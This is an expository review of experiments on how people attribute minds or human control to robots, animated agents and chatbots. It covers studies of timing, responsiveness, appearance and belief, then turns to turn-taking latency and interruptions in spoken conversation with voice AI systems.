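In a nonverbal Turing test, people judge from behaviour alone whether a human or a program is in control. For *Humans are Well Tuned to Detecting Agents Among Non-agents* (2015), Wykowska, Kajopoulos and colleagues ran one in which only the timing of a robot's movements varied. Participants sat facing two small robot arms that stood below a screen showing a photograph of a face. In each trial, one arm pointed left or right, a letter flashed up on one side, and the participant pressed a key to identify the letter.

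In half the blocks, a program started the arm exactly one second after a beep. In the other half, a light came on in a separate room and an experimenter pressed a key as fast as possible to start the arm. The average delay was about the same, but the experimenter's delays varied as human reactions do. After each of four blocks of eighty trials, participants said whether a human or a program had been in control. They were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

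A second experiment used the humanoid robot Nao and replaced the experimenter with a list of prerecorded human reaction times, which averaged 465 milliseconds. In the programmed blocks, the robot's delay was exactly 465 milliseconds every time. Participants believed that an experimenter might be controlling the robot, and identified the kind of block correctly 57 per cent of the time. They tended to mistake the human timing for a program when its delays were shorter and less varied. Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng (2016), in *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, report that participants in these tests did not know which hints they had used.

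Neither robot was responding to the participant. The experimenter in the other room was reacting to a light, and nobody was controlling Nao. The people who correctly answered "human" had noticed irregular delays, not any response to their own actions.

Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, tested whether a program could use this irregularity to pass as human. Participants took part in pairs, each doing a joint Simon task beside iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. In this task, two partners sit side by side and each presses a button for one of two signals. Either a program or the other participant, who was in another room, controlled when the robot pressed its button. According to *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, an announcement by the Italian Institute of Technology, where the researchers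 worked, the program slightly varied an average human profile. Its reaction times fell within the human range but were not distributed like a human's.

Participants recognised human control more often than chance would predict. When the program was in control, they guessed correctly about half the time, according to the news site Inverse. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that the robot passed their test. But if participants answered "human" more than half the time for the person and about half the time for the program, the program did not seem quite as human as the person. It still seemed human often enough that no participant could rely on their judgement. The range of its reaction times was apparently enough to make them unsure, even without the exact human pattern.

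As in Crowell's study, participants may have perceived a mind behind the robot rather than in it. In *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues (2021) asked about the robot itself. Participants watched iCub pretend to play solitaire, with eye and head movements either copied from a person or repeated in a single pattern. They then looked at pictures of the robot and chose between mental explanations, such as that it was pretending to be a gardener, and mechanical ones. On a scale from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental), the average was 43.4 after the human movements and 43.8 after the repetitive ones.

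On average, the 34 participants with usable data showed no difference in how often they chose mental explanations. In a further analysis of only the 21 participants who leaned strongly towards one kind of explanation, they chose mental explanations more often after watching the human movements. At most, human-like variability has a modest effect on whether onlookers attribute mental states to a robot, even though it helps them decide whether a person is operating it.

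Irregular timing can also have the opposite effect. *Gaze and movement adaptation in response to delayed robotic movement during turn-taking* notes that people may interpret a robot's delay as either a technical error or an intentional act. Participants in the Turing tests had been told that a human might be in control, which could explain uneven delays. Without that explanation, they might have thought the robot was faulty.

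### Watching and probing

Most students in Barone's first study judged the other agent by how it moved, as a spectator would. A spectator has little chance of telling a good replay from a live partner, because a person made the replayed movements too. To tell them apart, someone has to probe, as the infants in Movellan and Watson's study did when they made a sound and waited for the robot's response.

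Suppose a player on the invisible line stops and waits, and that a live partner comes back 80% of the time while a replay happens to pass by 25% of the time. One return then favours a live partner by 3.2 to 1 (0.8/0.25), and three returns in three independent attempts favour it by about 33 to 1 (3.2³). One failure to return favours the replay by nearly 4 to 1 (0.75/0.2). A player who only counts how often the other agent changes direction might learn nothing even after an hour, because the live partner and the replay change direction about equally often.

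People do not always probe when they could. Barone's students relied mainly on reciprocity only when they were asked whether the partner was live. Probing is also not always enough. It failed when students had only sound to go on, probably because half a minute of identical sounds gave them too little information. In the robot experiments, participants could not have learned anything by probing, because the delays did not depend on what they did. Human-like irregularity can therefore pass for responsiveness either because people do not test for the difference or because the situation does not let them.

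This is a problem for the simplest form of the responsiveness view, that people attribute a mind to a thing because it actually responds to them. A defender could say that it only has to seem to respond, and that the replay fooled people because it consisted of one person's responses to another. That would explain why the swinging program fooled far fewer people. But Wykowska's results suggest that irregular delays can be enough even when they are not responses to any partner. Participants may have compared what they saw with their existing idea of how people behave, which gives some support to the view that prior beliefs matter most.

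People can check whether someone is there more easily in conversation than with a series of identical sounds, because every question tests whether the other party has listened. But few people are likely to check whether a pause before the answer is related to what they asked.

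## Experiments that vary responsiveness and appearance together

Timing alone can persuade people that someone is there, and a face alone can make a machine seem able to feel, but studying each cue separately doesn't show which matters more when a machine has both. Experimenters therefore use factorial designs, which test every combination of the cues. Two cues with two levels each make four combinations. If people rate the responsive versions higher, averaged across appearances, responsiveness has a main effect. If the effect of responsiveness depends on the machine's appearance, the two cues interact.

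Few experiments cross responsiveness with appearance. Some related experiments vary behaviour that is not a response to the participant, and others vary what people believe about the machine instead of how it looks.

### A human-like face and a reliable gaze

Abubshait and Wiese (2017), in *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*, morphed a man's face with the head of a Meka S2 robot to make two faces, one 80 per cent human and the other 20 per cent. On each trial, one of the faces looked straight ahead from a screen, then left or right. Half a second later, the letter F or T appeared on one side, and the participant pressed a key to identify it. The letter appeared where the face was looking on 80 per cent of trials for 32 students and on 50 per cent for another 31, so the gaze did not predict the letter's position for the second group. Every student did 160 trials with each face.

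Before and after the trials with each face, students answered the question "Do you think this agent has a mind?" on an eight-point scale. The researchers also measured gaze following by taking each student's average reaction time when the letter appeared on the side opposite the gaze and subtracting the average when it appeared on the same side. A larger difference meant that the student's attention followed the gaze more.

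| Measure | Effect of the face | Effect of the gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Mind rating before the trials | 6.18 if human-like, 3.14 if robot-like | No reliable difference |
| Mind rating after the trials | 5.29 if human-like, 3.63 if robot-like | No reliable difference |
| Gaze following | No reliable difference | 26.4 ms if reliable, 15.4 ms if random |

Abubshait and Wiese found that a face's appearance changed how much mind students said it had, while its gaze changed how they acted. They offer two explanations. People may decide whether something has a mind from a single cue and ignore any cue that conflicts with it. Alternatively, behaviour may matter more while people are interacting with a machine, and appearance may matter more when they stop to judge what kind of thing it is.

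The experiment is a weak test of responsiveness, though, because the face looked left or right regardless of what the students did. Its reliability was how often its gaze predicted the letter's position. People have a good reason to follow any signal that is right four times out of five, and they might do the same for an arrow, so the gaze-following result need not involve a perceived mind. Real responsiveness might still have changed the ratings. Abubshait and Wiese also doubt that their question measured belief. They think the students were probably rating how much each face resembled things that have minds.

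Over the session, which lasted about half an hour, the human-like face's rating fell by almost a point and the robot-like face's rose by about half a point, whether the gaze was reliable or random. The gap between them shrank by nearly half, from 3.04 points to 1.66. The researchers suggest that people were disappointed because the human-like face's eyes jumped from one position to another, unlike human eyes, and were surprised that the robot-like face gave social signals at all.

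Being asked the same question twice might also have led students to change their answers. Abubshait and Wiese think this unlikely because the two ratings moved in opposite directions. But both ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, as they might well have if students felt they ought to revise their answers.

### An animated listener

Jonathan Gratch and his colleagues at the University of Southern California built the Rapport Agent, an animated figure that listens while a person tells it a story. A microphone and cameras track the speaker's voice and head. The figure nods when the speaker gets louder, asks a question, or uses a pitch pattern after which human listeners tend to give a backchannel. It also copies the speaker's nods, glances away and changes of posture. The software does not process the meaning of the words, so the speaker's voice and movements determine when the figure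 responds, and the content of the story hardly affects its responses.

*Can virtual humans be more engaging than real ones?* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which 46 people each retold a cartoon. Sixteen spoke to a virtual human called the Rapport Agent, twelve to the same figure making random movements, and eighteen to another participant face to face. The experimenters told everyone who saw the figure that it copied the movements of a human listener. People spoke for an average of 190 seconds to the Rapport Agent, 94 seconds to the randomly moving figure and 102 seconds to the other participant. They said "um" or broke off a word about once every eight seconds with the Rapport Agent and once every five seconds with the randomly moving figure. The three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had felt a connection with the listener.

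The random figure never nodded, so the benefit might have come from the nods themselves rather than their timing. The comparison with a human listener is also uncertain, because the researchers added that group later and did not assign people to the three groups at random.

Gratch, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents*, used a yoked control to separate the effect of nodding from the effect of its timing. Eighty-eight speakers retold scenes from a training video about sexual harassment. Twenty-four spoke to the Rapport Agent, and another 24 saw a replay of the movements it had made for an earlier speaker, so its nods were not timed to their own story. Twenty spoke to a figure that copied the head movements of a real listener, and 20 spoke to a listener face to face.

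On a rapport scale from 0 to 8, speakers gave the Rapport Agent 5.04 on average and the replay 4.79, which is not a reliable difference. The researchers also matched twelve speakers who had seen the live nods with twelve who had seen the same nods replayed, and compared their speech. Those who saw the replay averaged 15.75 fillers such as "um", compared with 8.00 for those who saw the Rapport Agent. They also talked for longer, which explains part of the gap, but they still used more fillers per minute (6.1 against 3.8). Badly timed nods seem to have disrupted people's speech without making them feel much less rapport.

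Even this result is tentative. It rests on twelve pairs, and the researchers tested some twenty measures, of which four differed.

Speakers found the figure that copied a real listener less natural than the Rapport Agent software (2.63 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 8) and more distracting. Gratch and colleagues suggest this was because human listeners often respond with their faces and the system did not transmit facial expressions, so speakers could see too little of the listener's reaction for it to help.

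### Does it matter who is nodding?

The speakers in both experiments thought that a person was watching them through the figure, so they may have felt rapport with that person. *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010) tested whether this belief matters. The researchers told about half of 83 people that the figure was a computer program and the others that it copied another participant. Everyone actually met the Rapport Agent, which asked three questions in a recorded woman's voice, including one about the biggest disappointment in the person's life. For about half of each group, the figure nodded as the person spoke and again at the end of each answer. For the others, it breathed, blinked and shifted its posture but never nodded.

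The researchers were testing two rival theories. The psychologist Blascovich and his colleagues proposed the Threshold Model of Social Influence, which holds that people respond socially to a figure if they think a person controls it. If they think it is a program, they respond socially only when its behaviour is realistic enough to compensate. This threshold concerns belief and behaviour, whereas the one Martini and colleagues proposed concerns faces. The other theory, which Clifford Nass and his colleagues called Ethopoeia, holds that social cues, such as speech and back-and-forth interaction, trigger social habits automatically, whatever their source. A revised version adds that more cues produce stronger responses.

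People said almost twice as much to the nodding figure (226 words versus 119) and felt more strongly that they and the figure were aware of each other. They also rated it as weaker and more naive, probably because it nodded at everything they said. Belief changed only one measure, with people who thought they had talked to a program feeling more ashamed or scared afterwards.

The Threshold Model predicted that people who thought they were talking to a program that never nodded would respond less socially than the other three groups. The data showed no such interaction, and von der Pütten and colleagues favour the revised version of Ethopoeia. However, they tested about twenty measures, so at the usual significance level chance alone would produce about one effect of belief, which is the number they found. The three effects of nodding are only somewhat better evidence.

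The nodding figure also differed from the still one in two ways at once, because it nodded and its nods were well timed. Von der Pütten, Krämer and Gratch report in *Who's there?*, a separate account of the same experiment, that people rated statements about how much they and the figure paid attention to each other 4.78 out of 7 on average, but statements about sharing or affecting each other's emotions only 3.30.

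The word counts from the three experiments with the Rapport Agent conflict with one another.

| What people talked about | Words to the responsive figure | Words to the comparison figure | What the comparison figure did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cartoon | 481 | 273 | Moved at random, without nodding |
| A video about sexual harassment (12 matched pairs) | 299 | 459 | Replayed nods from another session |
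| Their own lives | 226 | 119 | Blinked and shifted posture, without nodding |

People said more to the responsive figure than to one that never nodded, but less than to one that nodded at the wrong moments. Nods may encourage people to go on whatever their timing, while badly timed nods may also make them repeat or rephrase themselves. Gratch and colleagues suggest another explanation, that speakers worried about how they sounded while retelling a story about harassment. Either way, a longer story does not reliably show that the speaker perceives more mind in the listener.

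Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues (2012), in *Does Humanity Matter?*, varied the cues more drastically. They asked 90 people the same three questions, either through the animated Rapport Agent or as text in a chat window, and told half of each group that another participant was asking. Everyone answered aloud. People who saw the agent felt more mutual awareness, described their partner less negatively and reported paying more attention. Belief affected ratings only on the social presence scale, where people who thought their partner was human averaged 4.18 out of 7 and those who thought it was a computer averaged 3.24. Again, the effects of belief and interface did not interact.

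In Appel and colleagues' experiment, the animated figure had a face, a voice and well-timed nods, and the chat window had none of these, so it is unclear from the experiment which of them mattered. They also point out that a spoken question demands more attention than a written one that stays on the screen.

They put little weight on the effect of belief because the social presence scale refers to "the person", which suits a human partner better than a program. But one of its statements is that the person appears to be conscious and alive, so it comes closer than the other scales to measuring perceived experience. Scores on it changed with what people had heard about their partner, but not with the partner's face, voice or nods. The same scale showed no effect of belief in the earlier experiment with 83 people, so the finding is not yet reliable, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison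 with a better questionnaire.

### Chatbots that repeat the user's words

Responsiveness in a text chat depends mostly on what the messages say. Researchers call it message interactivity, the degree to which each message builds on what the other party has already said. A reply that acknowledges the user's last remark before answering it is more interactive than one that only answers.

In *Humanizing chatbots*, Go and Sundar (2019) varied three things in one experiment: a live chat's interactivity, its appearance, and whether participants were told they were talking to a chatbot or a person. The 141 participants, recruited online, imagined buying a digital camera as a birthday present and used the chat in an online shop. The chat showed either a human-like avatar or a plain speech bubble, according to Penn State's *Adding human touch to unchatty chatbots may lead to bigger letdown*. In the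 high-interactivity version only, each reply repeated part of what the participant had written. Each of the eight combinations had about eighteen people.

High interactivity made up for the lack of a human-like avatar, but the avatar did not make up for low interactivity in the same way. People who saw the avatar but got less interactive replies were disappointed, and people responded better to the less interactive chat when it had no human-like features. Telling participants they were talking to a person also raised their expectations of interactivity.

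Sundar attributes the pattern to expectations. People expect a lively exchange from an avatar with a human face, and they judge the chat by that standard. They expect little from a speech bubble, so they are pleasantly surprised when the replies build on what they said. On this account, adding a human face to a chatbot that does not follow the conversation makes the chatbot worse.

A person wrote every reply, including those that participants thought came from a chatbot. This kept the quality of the answers fairly even, but it also made both versions responsive by the standards of 2019, since someone read and answered each message even in the low-interactivity version. The experiment therefore compares ordinary human replies with slightly more attentive ones. Comparing attentive replies with those of a chatbot that often misunderstood its users might have shown a much larger effect. The small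 change that did matter is one that ELIZA made in most of its replies, by putting the user's own words into a question.

Repeating words is only one way of seeming human in conversation. Tsai and Chuan (2024) remark that Go and Sundar describe human communication mainly in terms of this kind of contingency. Tsai and Chuan argue for studying visual and conversational cues together, and they examine whether these cues affect people's view of a brand partly by changing how warm the chatbot seems.

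### Robots that mirror, greet and play

Experiments with physical robots come closest to the situation that designers care about, and their results are the least consistent. In *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019) varied movement but used the same robot, QBo, throughout. QBo is about 46 centimetres tall and has wheels, no limbs and a round head with webcams for eyes. Fifty-three people each attended two sessions a week apart. In one session, the person and QBo turned their heads in synchrony, and in the other they did not. About half the participants led the movements themselves, and QBo led for the rest.

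When the person led in the synchronous session, a sensor on their cap let QBo mirror their movements in real time. In the other session, QBo moved randomly. The comparison resembles the experiments with infants, in which the same object either reacted or did not.

Heijnen and colleagues tested two opposite predictions. The robot QBo might seem more human when it copied participants' movements, because moving alike would make it seem more similar to them. Or it might seem more human when it did not copy, because an unpredictable robot appears to have a will of its own. They used questionnaires with statements such as "QBo has complex feelings" and let participants share a small sum of money with the robot.

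Neither prediction held. People who led the movements averaged 26.3 after mirroring and 28.6 after random movement on a ten-item questionnaire scored from 10 to 70. They offered the robot 33 per cent of the money after mirroring and 29 per cent after random movement. Neither difference was reliable. The data were also too weak to establish that mirroring has no effect, since a Bayesian analysis of the questionnaires favoured that conclusion by less than two to one.

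Two details may explain the result. First, the experimenters told people who led the non-synchronous session that QBo would avoid copying them, so its random movements may have looked like responses to theirs. Second, immediate copying resembles a mirror, and on Watson's account a perfect match suggests oneself rather than another agent. Gratch and colleagues cite an experiment in which a virtual character was more persuasive when it copied a person's head movements after a four-second delay, although a similar experiment by another researcher found no significant difference.

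In another experiment with the child-sized robot iCub, the robot's behaviour did affect how people explained its actions. In *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024) describe how participants watched short films beside iCub. In the human-like condition, it greeted them, made eye contact and invited them to watch, while a hidden operator controlled the conversation. It then laughed at funny scenes and seemed worried at frightening ones. In the mechanical condition, it made no eye contact, appeared to calibrate its motors and beeped during the films.

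Participants explained pictures of iCub, as in the solitaire experiment, before and after the films. They leaned further towards mental explanations after the human-like condition but did not change after the mechanical one. A later experiment in Singapore replicated the result.

Because eye contact, speech and emotional reactions changed together, we cannot tell from the experiment which of them mattered. Only the greeting and the eye contact depended on the participant. The laughter depended on the film, and a participant could also take it as a statement about what the robot felt. The result therefore fits both the responsiveness view and the view that words and beliefs matter most. It is still useful to compare with the solitaire experiment, in which human-like eye and head movements alone made no difference on average.

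*A Robot by Any Other Frame* (Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues, 2020) tested the effects of a robot's behaviour and description, first separately online and then together in a laboratory. People rated Nao, a small humanoid robot, from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire based on the 2007 survey of mind perception. In the first experiment, 77 people saw a picture of Nao with a description. Ratings averaged 2.79 when the description suggested a lot of mind and 2.14 when it suggested little. In the second, 62 people watched videos of Nao playing the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A sociable version, which looked at its partner, waved, nodded, said "we" and said that it really enjoyed the game, scored 2.39. A plain version, which looked only at the puzzle and repeated the same phrases, scored 1.79. Both differences were large, but the researchers excluded 170 of the 232 people who completed the second survey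 because they failed an attention check.

The third experiment paired each of the two descriptions with each of the two kinds of behaviour. Ninety-nine students in Uppsala each read a description and then played the puzzle with the robot in person.

| Robot's behaviour | Description suggesting little mind | Description suggesting a lot of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.15 | 2.48 |
| Sociable | 2.47 | 2.54 |

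None of the differences was reliable. Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively suggest that a real encounter gives people many more clues to a robot's mind than a picture or a video does, so each clue counts for less. The plain robot was also responsive. It followed the game through a camera, took its turn at the right time and commented on the person's moves. If playing with a responsive robot already makes it seem to have some mind, waving and saying "we" may add little.

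In the laboratory, where the robot was physically present, description and behaviour each raised the average by 0.19 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with about three-quarters online. Neither laboratory effect was statistically significant, but both went in the expected direction, and an experiment would need several hundred people to detect effects of that size reliably. The differences between the online and laboratory effects also fell short of significance (p = 0.069 for the description and 0.107 for behaviour). These cues probably matter less in person than online, but the laboratory experiment does not establish whether they matter in person at all.

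### Four accounts of how cues combine

A designer who can afford to improve only the face or only the responses needs to know how the two cues combine. The experiments suggest four possibilities:

- Cues add up, so that each raises perceived mind by the same amount whether or not the other is present.
- Cues compensate, so that one makes up for the lack of the other and having both is little better than having one.
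- Perceived mind stays low until the cues together pass a threshold and then jumps.
- A mismatch carries a penalty, so that human-like looks make a machine seem worse if its behaviour does not live up to them.

The invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what each account predicts for four machines. The last column gives the interaction, which is the rating with both cues, minus each rating with only one cue, plus the rating with neither.

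| Account | Neither cue | Human-like looks only | Responsive only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Compensating | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | −1 |
| Threshold that one cue is enough to pass | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Threshold that takes both cues | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Mismatch penalty | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |

Four groups are often too few to tell the accounts apart. A negative interaction fits compensation, but it also fits a threshold that a single cue can pass. It can even appear when the cues add up, if ratings of the machine with both cues reach the top of the scale. To find a threshold, experimenters have to vary each cue in several steps, as Martini and colleagues did with faces. A mismatch penalty is easier to recognise, because a human-looking machine with poor responses should score below a plain one with the same responses.

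The experiment by Johnson and colleagues with the furry object is one of the few that vary appearance and responsiveness independently. Infants' gaze-following scores were 1.54 when the object had a face and responded to them, 1.18 when it only had a face, 1.35 when it only responded, and −0.46 when it did neither. The two cues together therefore raised the score by 1.45 less than the sum of their separate effects. This fits compensation, where one cue makes up for the lack of the other, or a low threshold that a single cue can meet, though adults who judge a machine's mind may combine the cues differently.

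Go and Sundar's results fit the idea that responsive replies compensate for a chatbot's plain appearance, while a human-like chatbot is rated lower when its replies don't match its appearance. Both effects would follow if people judge replies against what the avatar led them to expect. Abubshait and Wiese's experiment may show another case of mismatch, since the human-like face's rating fell by almost a point after its eyes moved.

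Some evidence suggests that the effects of different human-like cues add up. Von der Pütten and colleagues cite an experiment on persuasion in which realistic behaviour and the belief that a person was in control each raised social presence, without interacting. *Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots*, a field experiment, also treats human-like features as additive. A retailer's chatbot that bought used clothes displayed a random selection of humour, delays before replying and social presence. More human-like chatbots completed more transactions, but customers also became more sensitive to the size of the offer. The experiment measured sales, not how much mind customers perceived.

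Most of the laboratory studies found no interaction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the two effects add up. In a design with four equal groups of *n* people, the standard error of a main effect is σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is 2σ/√*n*, and detecting one of the same size in points takes four times as many people. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment by von der Pütten and colleagues had a good chance of detecting an interaction only if it was larger than about 1.25 standard deviations. A study of that size could find no interaction whichever of the four accounts is true.

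### When a human-like cue stops being informative

The accounts above describe ratings. For the narrower question of whether someone is talking to a person or a machine, it is possible to calculate how much a cue should count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of people reply promptly and 30 per cent of machines do. Someone who has no other information, and thinks a person and a machine equally likely, gets a prompt reply. The odds of a person are then

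odds after the reply = odds before × (share of people who reply promptly ÷ share of machines that do) = 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.3) = 3

A prompt reply favours "human" by three to one. A slow reply is stronger evidence, favouring "machine" by seven to one, because 70 per cent of machines are slow but only 10 per cent of people are.

Suppose engineers improve the machines until 90 per cent of them reply promptly. The ratio becomes 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so neither a prompt reply nor a slow one is evidence of who sent it. People who learned what to expect from older machines may not notice the change. If they still assume that only 30 per cent of machines are prompt, they will go on treating each prompt reply as evidence of a person.

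The same arithmetic shows when cues should add up. Suppose that every person sounds human, that 30 per cent of machines do, and that a machine's voice has no connection with its speed. Only 9 per cent of machines are then both prompt and human-sounding, so the two cues together favour "human" by 0.9 ÷ 0.09, or ten to one. Each cue multiplies the odds, so their effects add on a logarithmic scale. But if the same machines are both prompt and human-sounding, 30 per cent have both features, the odds return to three to one, and a human voice adds nothing to a prompt reply. The second case is probably closer to the truth for current voice assistants, because developers tend to improve voice and timing in the same products.

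This model describes how people judge whether something is human, not whether it has a mind. Someone who is certain they are talking to a program starts with zero odds that it is human, and no voice or reply speed can raise those odds. Yet people can perceive a mind in something they know is a machine. The calculation also requires the rates at which people and machines reply promptly, which can be measured. Because nobody can count how many of the machines that reply promptly have minds, there is no corresponding ratio for how strongly a prompt reply should suggest a mind.

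## Reply gaps, interruptions and listening signals in spoken conversation with AI

In measurements of spoken conversation, most voice systems take a second or more to reply, several times as long as people do, but a few experimental models now reply as fast as people.

### How people answer so quickly

Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put the gap between turns at about 200 milliseconds. Meyer (2023), in *Timing in Conversation*, describes a study of ten languages in which the median gap between a yes/no question and its answer ranged from 0 to 300 milliseconds. *Human turn-taking development*, a review of how children learn to take turns, cites an average of 59 milliseconds across 24 languages. Averages may be lower because a reply that starts before the other person has finished can count as a negative gap.

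People need longer than this to prepare even a single word. In laboratory experiments, they take 600 to 800 milliseconds to name a drawing of a common object, and a simple sentence can take a second or more. Someone who waited for the other person to finish before planning an answer would therefore always be late.

Levinson and Torreira propose that people listen and plan at the same time. A listener works out early on whether the speaker is, for example, asking or offering something, and roughly what it is about. The listener then prepares a reply and holds it until the turn seems about to end. A customer who hears a barista say "What can" already knows enough to plan an order.

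One experiment that Meyer reviews supports this account. People answered quiz questions in which the decisive clue, such as "007" in a question about James Bond, came either in the middle or at the end. They answered about 300 milliseconds sooner when the clue came early, so they must have begun planning before the question ended. But people do not always plan as early as they can. In another experiment, people who could have prepared a description well in advance usually began preparing it only when the other speaker was about to name the last of four objects. Meyer suggests that waiting saves the effort of keeping a finished sentence in mind.

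A quick reply between people therefore shows that the listener was following closely enough to predict what was coming. In 2022, Emma Templeton and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested whether people also sense this in conversation. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* summarises their finding that people whose conversations had shorter gaps enjoyed them more and felt more connected to their partners. Templeton's team then edited recordings of conversations to make the gaps shorter or longer. People who heard the shorter gaps thought the speakers were more connected than those who heard the same conversation with longer ones.

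In Templeton's experiment, the researchers made speakers in recorded conversations seem closer just by shortening the silences, so someone who controls the recording can fake this signal of connection. Templeton told PsyPost, in *How fast you respond to someone during conversation is a signal of how connected you are* (2022), that she did not think people could fake such quick replies, because the only way to respond that fast is to understand the other person and anticipate where they are going. That is plausible for two people talking, but a company that builds a voice system has the same control over its replies as the researchers had over the recordings.

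The gap is also a weak guide to any particular conversation. *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* found that better listeners replied faster, but a large difference in listening went with only a small difference in speed (standardised coefficient −0.14). Friends are comfortable with long gaps that strangers find awkward.

### Why voice systems are slow

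Most voice systems are cascaded, which means that separate programs handle each stage of a reply and pass the result on to the next. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, describe the stages in a system that the company Hippocratic AI uses for phone calls with patients:

1. The system detects that the person has stopped speaking.
2. A speech recogniser finishes turning the audio into text.
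3. A language model starts to write a reply.
4. A speech synthesiser turns the first words into sound.
5. The sound travels to the person's device and plays.

The first two stages typically take 150 to 300 milliseconds together, and synthesis takes another 100 to 200. Mukherjee and colleagues aim for a language model that starts writing within about 500 milliseconds. The total is 750 to 1,000 milliseconds before any transmission delay, which is four or five times the usual gap between turns when people talk to each other. Simpler systems are much slower. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (Soltani and Boulianne, 2026) reports delays of seven to eight seconds in a test with a small language model running on one graphics card, with most of that time spent generating the text.

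According to *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025), most commercial systems detect the end of a turn by waiting for a set period of silence. But people also pause mid-turn, and Soltani and Boulianne collected many such pauses of more than 0.7 seconds from real conversations. A system that waits half a second will start talking during those pauses. One that waits a full second will interrupt less often, but each reply will come at least a second after the person finishes, however fast the rest of the system is. People largely avoid this problem by using words, grammar and intonation to predict the end of a turn.

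Full-duplex models can listen while they speak, and many process speech directly instead of converting it to text and back. Moshi, an early example, represents the user's speech and its own as two parallel streams. Such a model learns from recorded conversations when to speak and when to stay silent, instead of following a fixed rule about how much silence ends a turn. It can also retain the tone and hesitation that a transcript loses. Some cascaded systems, which do convert speech to text and back, now come close to full-duplex behaviour by recognising speech in small pieces and choosing after each one whether to wait, respond or give a backchannel such as "mm-hm".

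Full-duplex models can reply as fast as people, but they often speak too soon. In tests reported in *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-Duplex Models* (Züfle, Polák and colleagues, 2026), Moshi began its replies 0.16 seconds after the user finished, and PersonaPplex, a later model, began 0.22 seconds after. Both also started to reply during 44 to 53 per cent of the pauses in which the user had not finished. Telling whether a user has paused or finished is now a harder problem than replying quickly.

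### What delays do to people's impressions

Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, had 54 people talk to nine animated characters in virtual reality, including a shop manager, a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer. A language model wrote the characters' replies during the conversation. The characters answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, they either stood and looked at the person, showed a loading icon above their heads and made a processing sound, or touched their chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see". Each participant experienced all nine combinations, one per character.

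When nothing filled the wait, participants rated characters that took 6.5 seconds to reply as less engaging and less competent than those that took 1.5 seconds, and felt more awkward with them. At the end, 31 of the 54 participants chose a character with the shortest delay as their favourite, and 33 chose one with the longest as their least favourite. After allowing for the other factors, the delay accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation in how quick people thought the reply was, but only 7 per cent of the variation in competence ratings and 2 per cent in discomfort ratings.

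The chin-touching and "Hmm" made the two longer delays seem shorter, while the icon and sound made no reliable difference. Neither reliably improved ratings of engagement, competence or anything else the researchers asked about. Maslych and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot seemed less intelligent and less likeable when it used simple fillers such as "uh", but not when it used fuller ones such as "let me think". Most of their own participants still preferred the human-like fillers for future systems, and 35 ranked them first.

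Fillers show how a machine can respond promptly without having understood anything. "Hmm, let's see" fits almost any question, so a character can say it before the language model has produced a word. A person who says this may also be stalling, but has usually at least heard that there was a question.

The experiment provides little evidence about replies at human speed. Its shortest delay was 1.5 seconds, the fastest the system could respond, which is more than seven times the usual gap between people. Participants also pressed a button to speak, which showed when they had finished. The experiment therefore left out the hardest part of taking turns, which is telling a pause from the end of a turn.

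### Interruptions

Without the button, the system may treat anything a person says as its cue to speak. Rudaz and colleagues studied this using conversation analysis, which examines recordings in detail to see how each action follows from the last. They recorded 100 encounters between museum visitors and the robot Pepper in 2022, and eleven between people in Brittany and ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in 2025. Pepper followed hand-written rules and ChatGPT used a modern language model, but both seem to have relied on silence to detect when a person had finished speaking.

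In the excerpts that Rudaz and colleagues analysed, people adjusted what they said to avoid accidentally triggering the machine. Systems that use silence to detect the end of a turn can treat even an "uh huh" as a complete turn and answer it, or stop mid-sentence. People therefore held "aside sequences", exchanges with one another that the machine could not detect, for instance by using gestures. One first-time user of ChatGPT's voice mode began by talking to it as she would to a person, but gradually stopped doing so.

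A machine that answers every stretch of speech and never speaks otherwise is extremely responsive by the measures used in the infant studies. Both of Watson's contingency indices are close to 1, as they are for a mirror. But the machine cannot tell whether the speech was meant for it or called for an answer. The people in these recordings learned to manage it much as one learns where a motion sensor is. But people also gesture behind other people's backs to keep things from them, so the asides do not prove that they saw the machine as a mere device. Rudaz and colleagues analysed people's behaviour but did not ask them what they thought the machine was.

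Interruptions also came up in an experiment that was not designed to test them. In *Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in virtual reality talked to an animated counsellor about moderately personal questions. Each person had four conversations. In two, the counsellor gave attuned replies, which reflected back details of what the person had said, recognised the feelings behind it and offered reassurance. In the other two, the counsellor acknowledged the answers neutrally. In one conversation of each kind, it also copied the person's smiles, frowns, head tilts and slouching after a delay of about two to four seconds.

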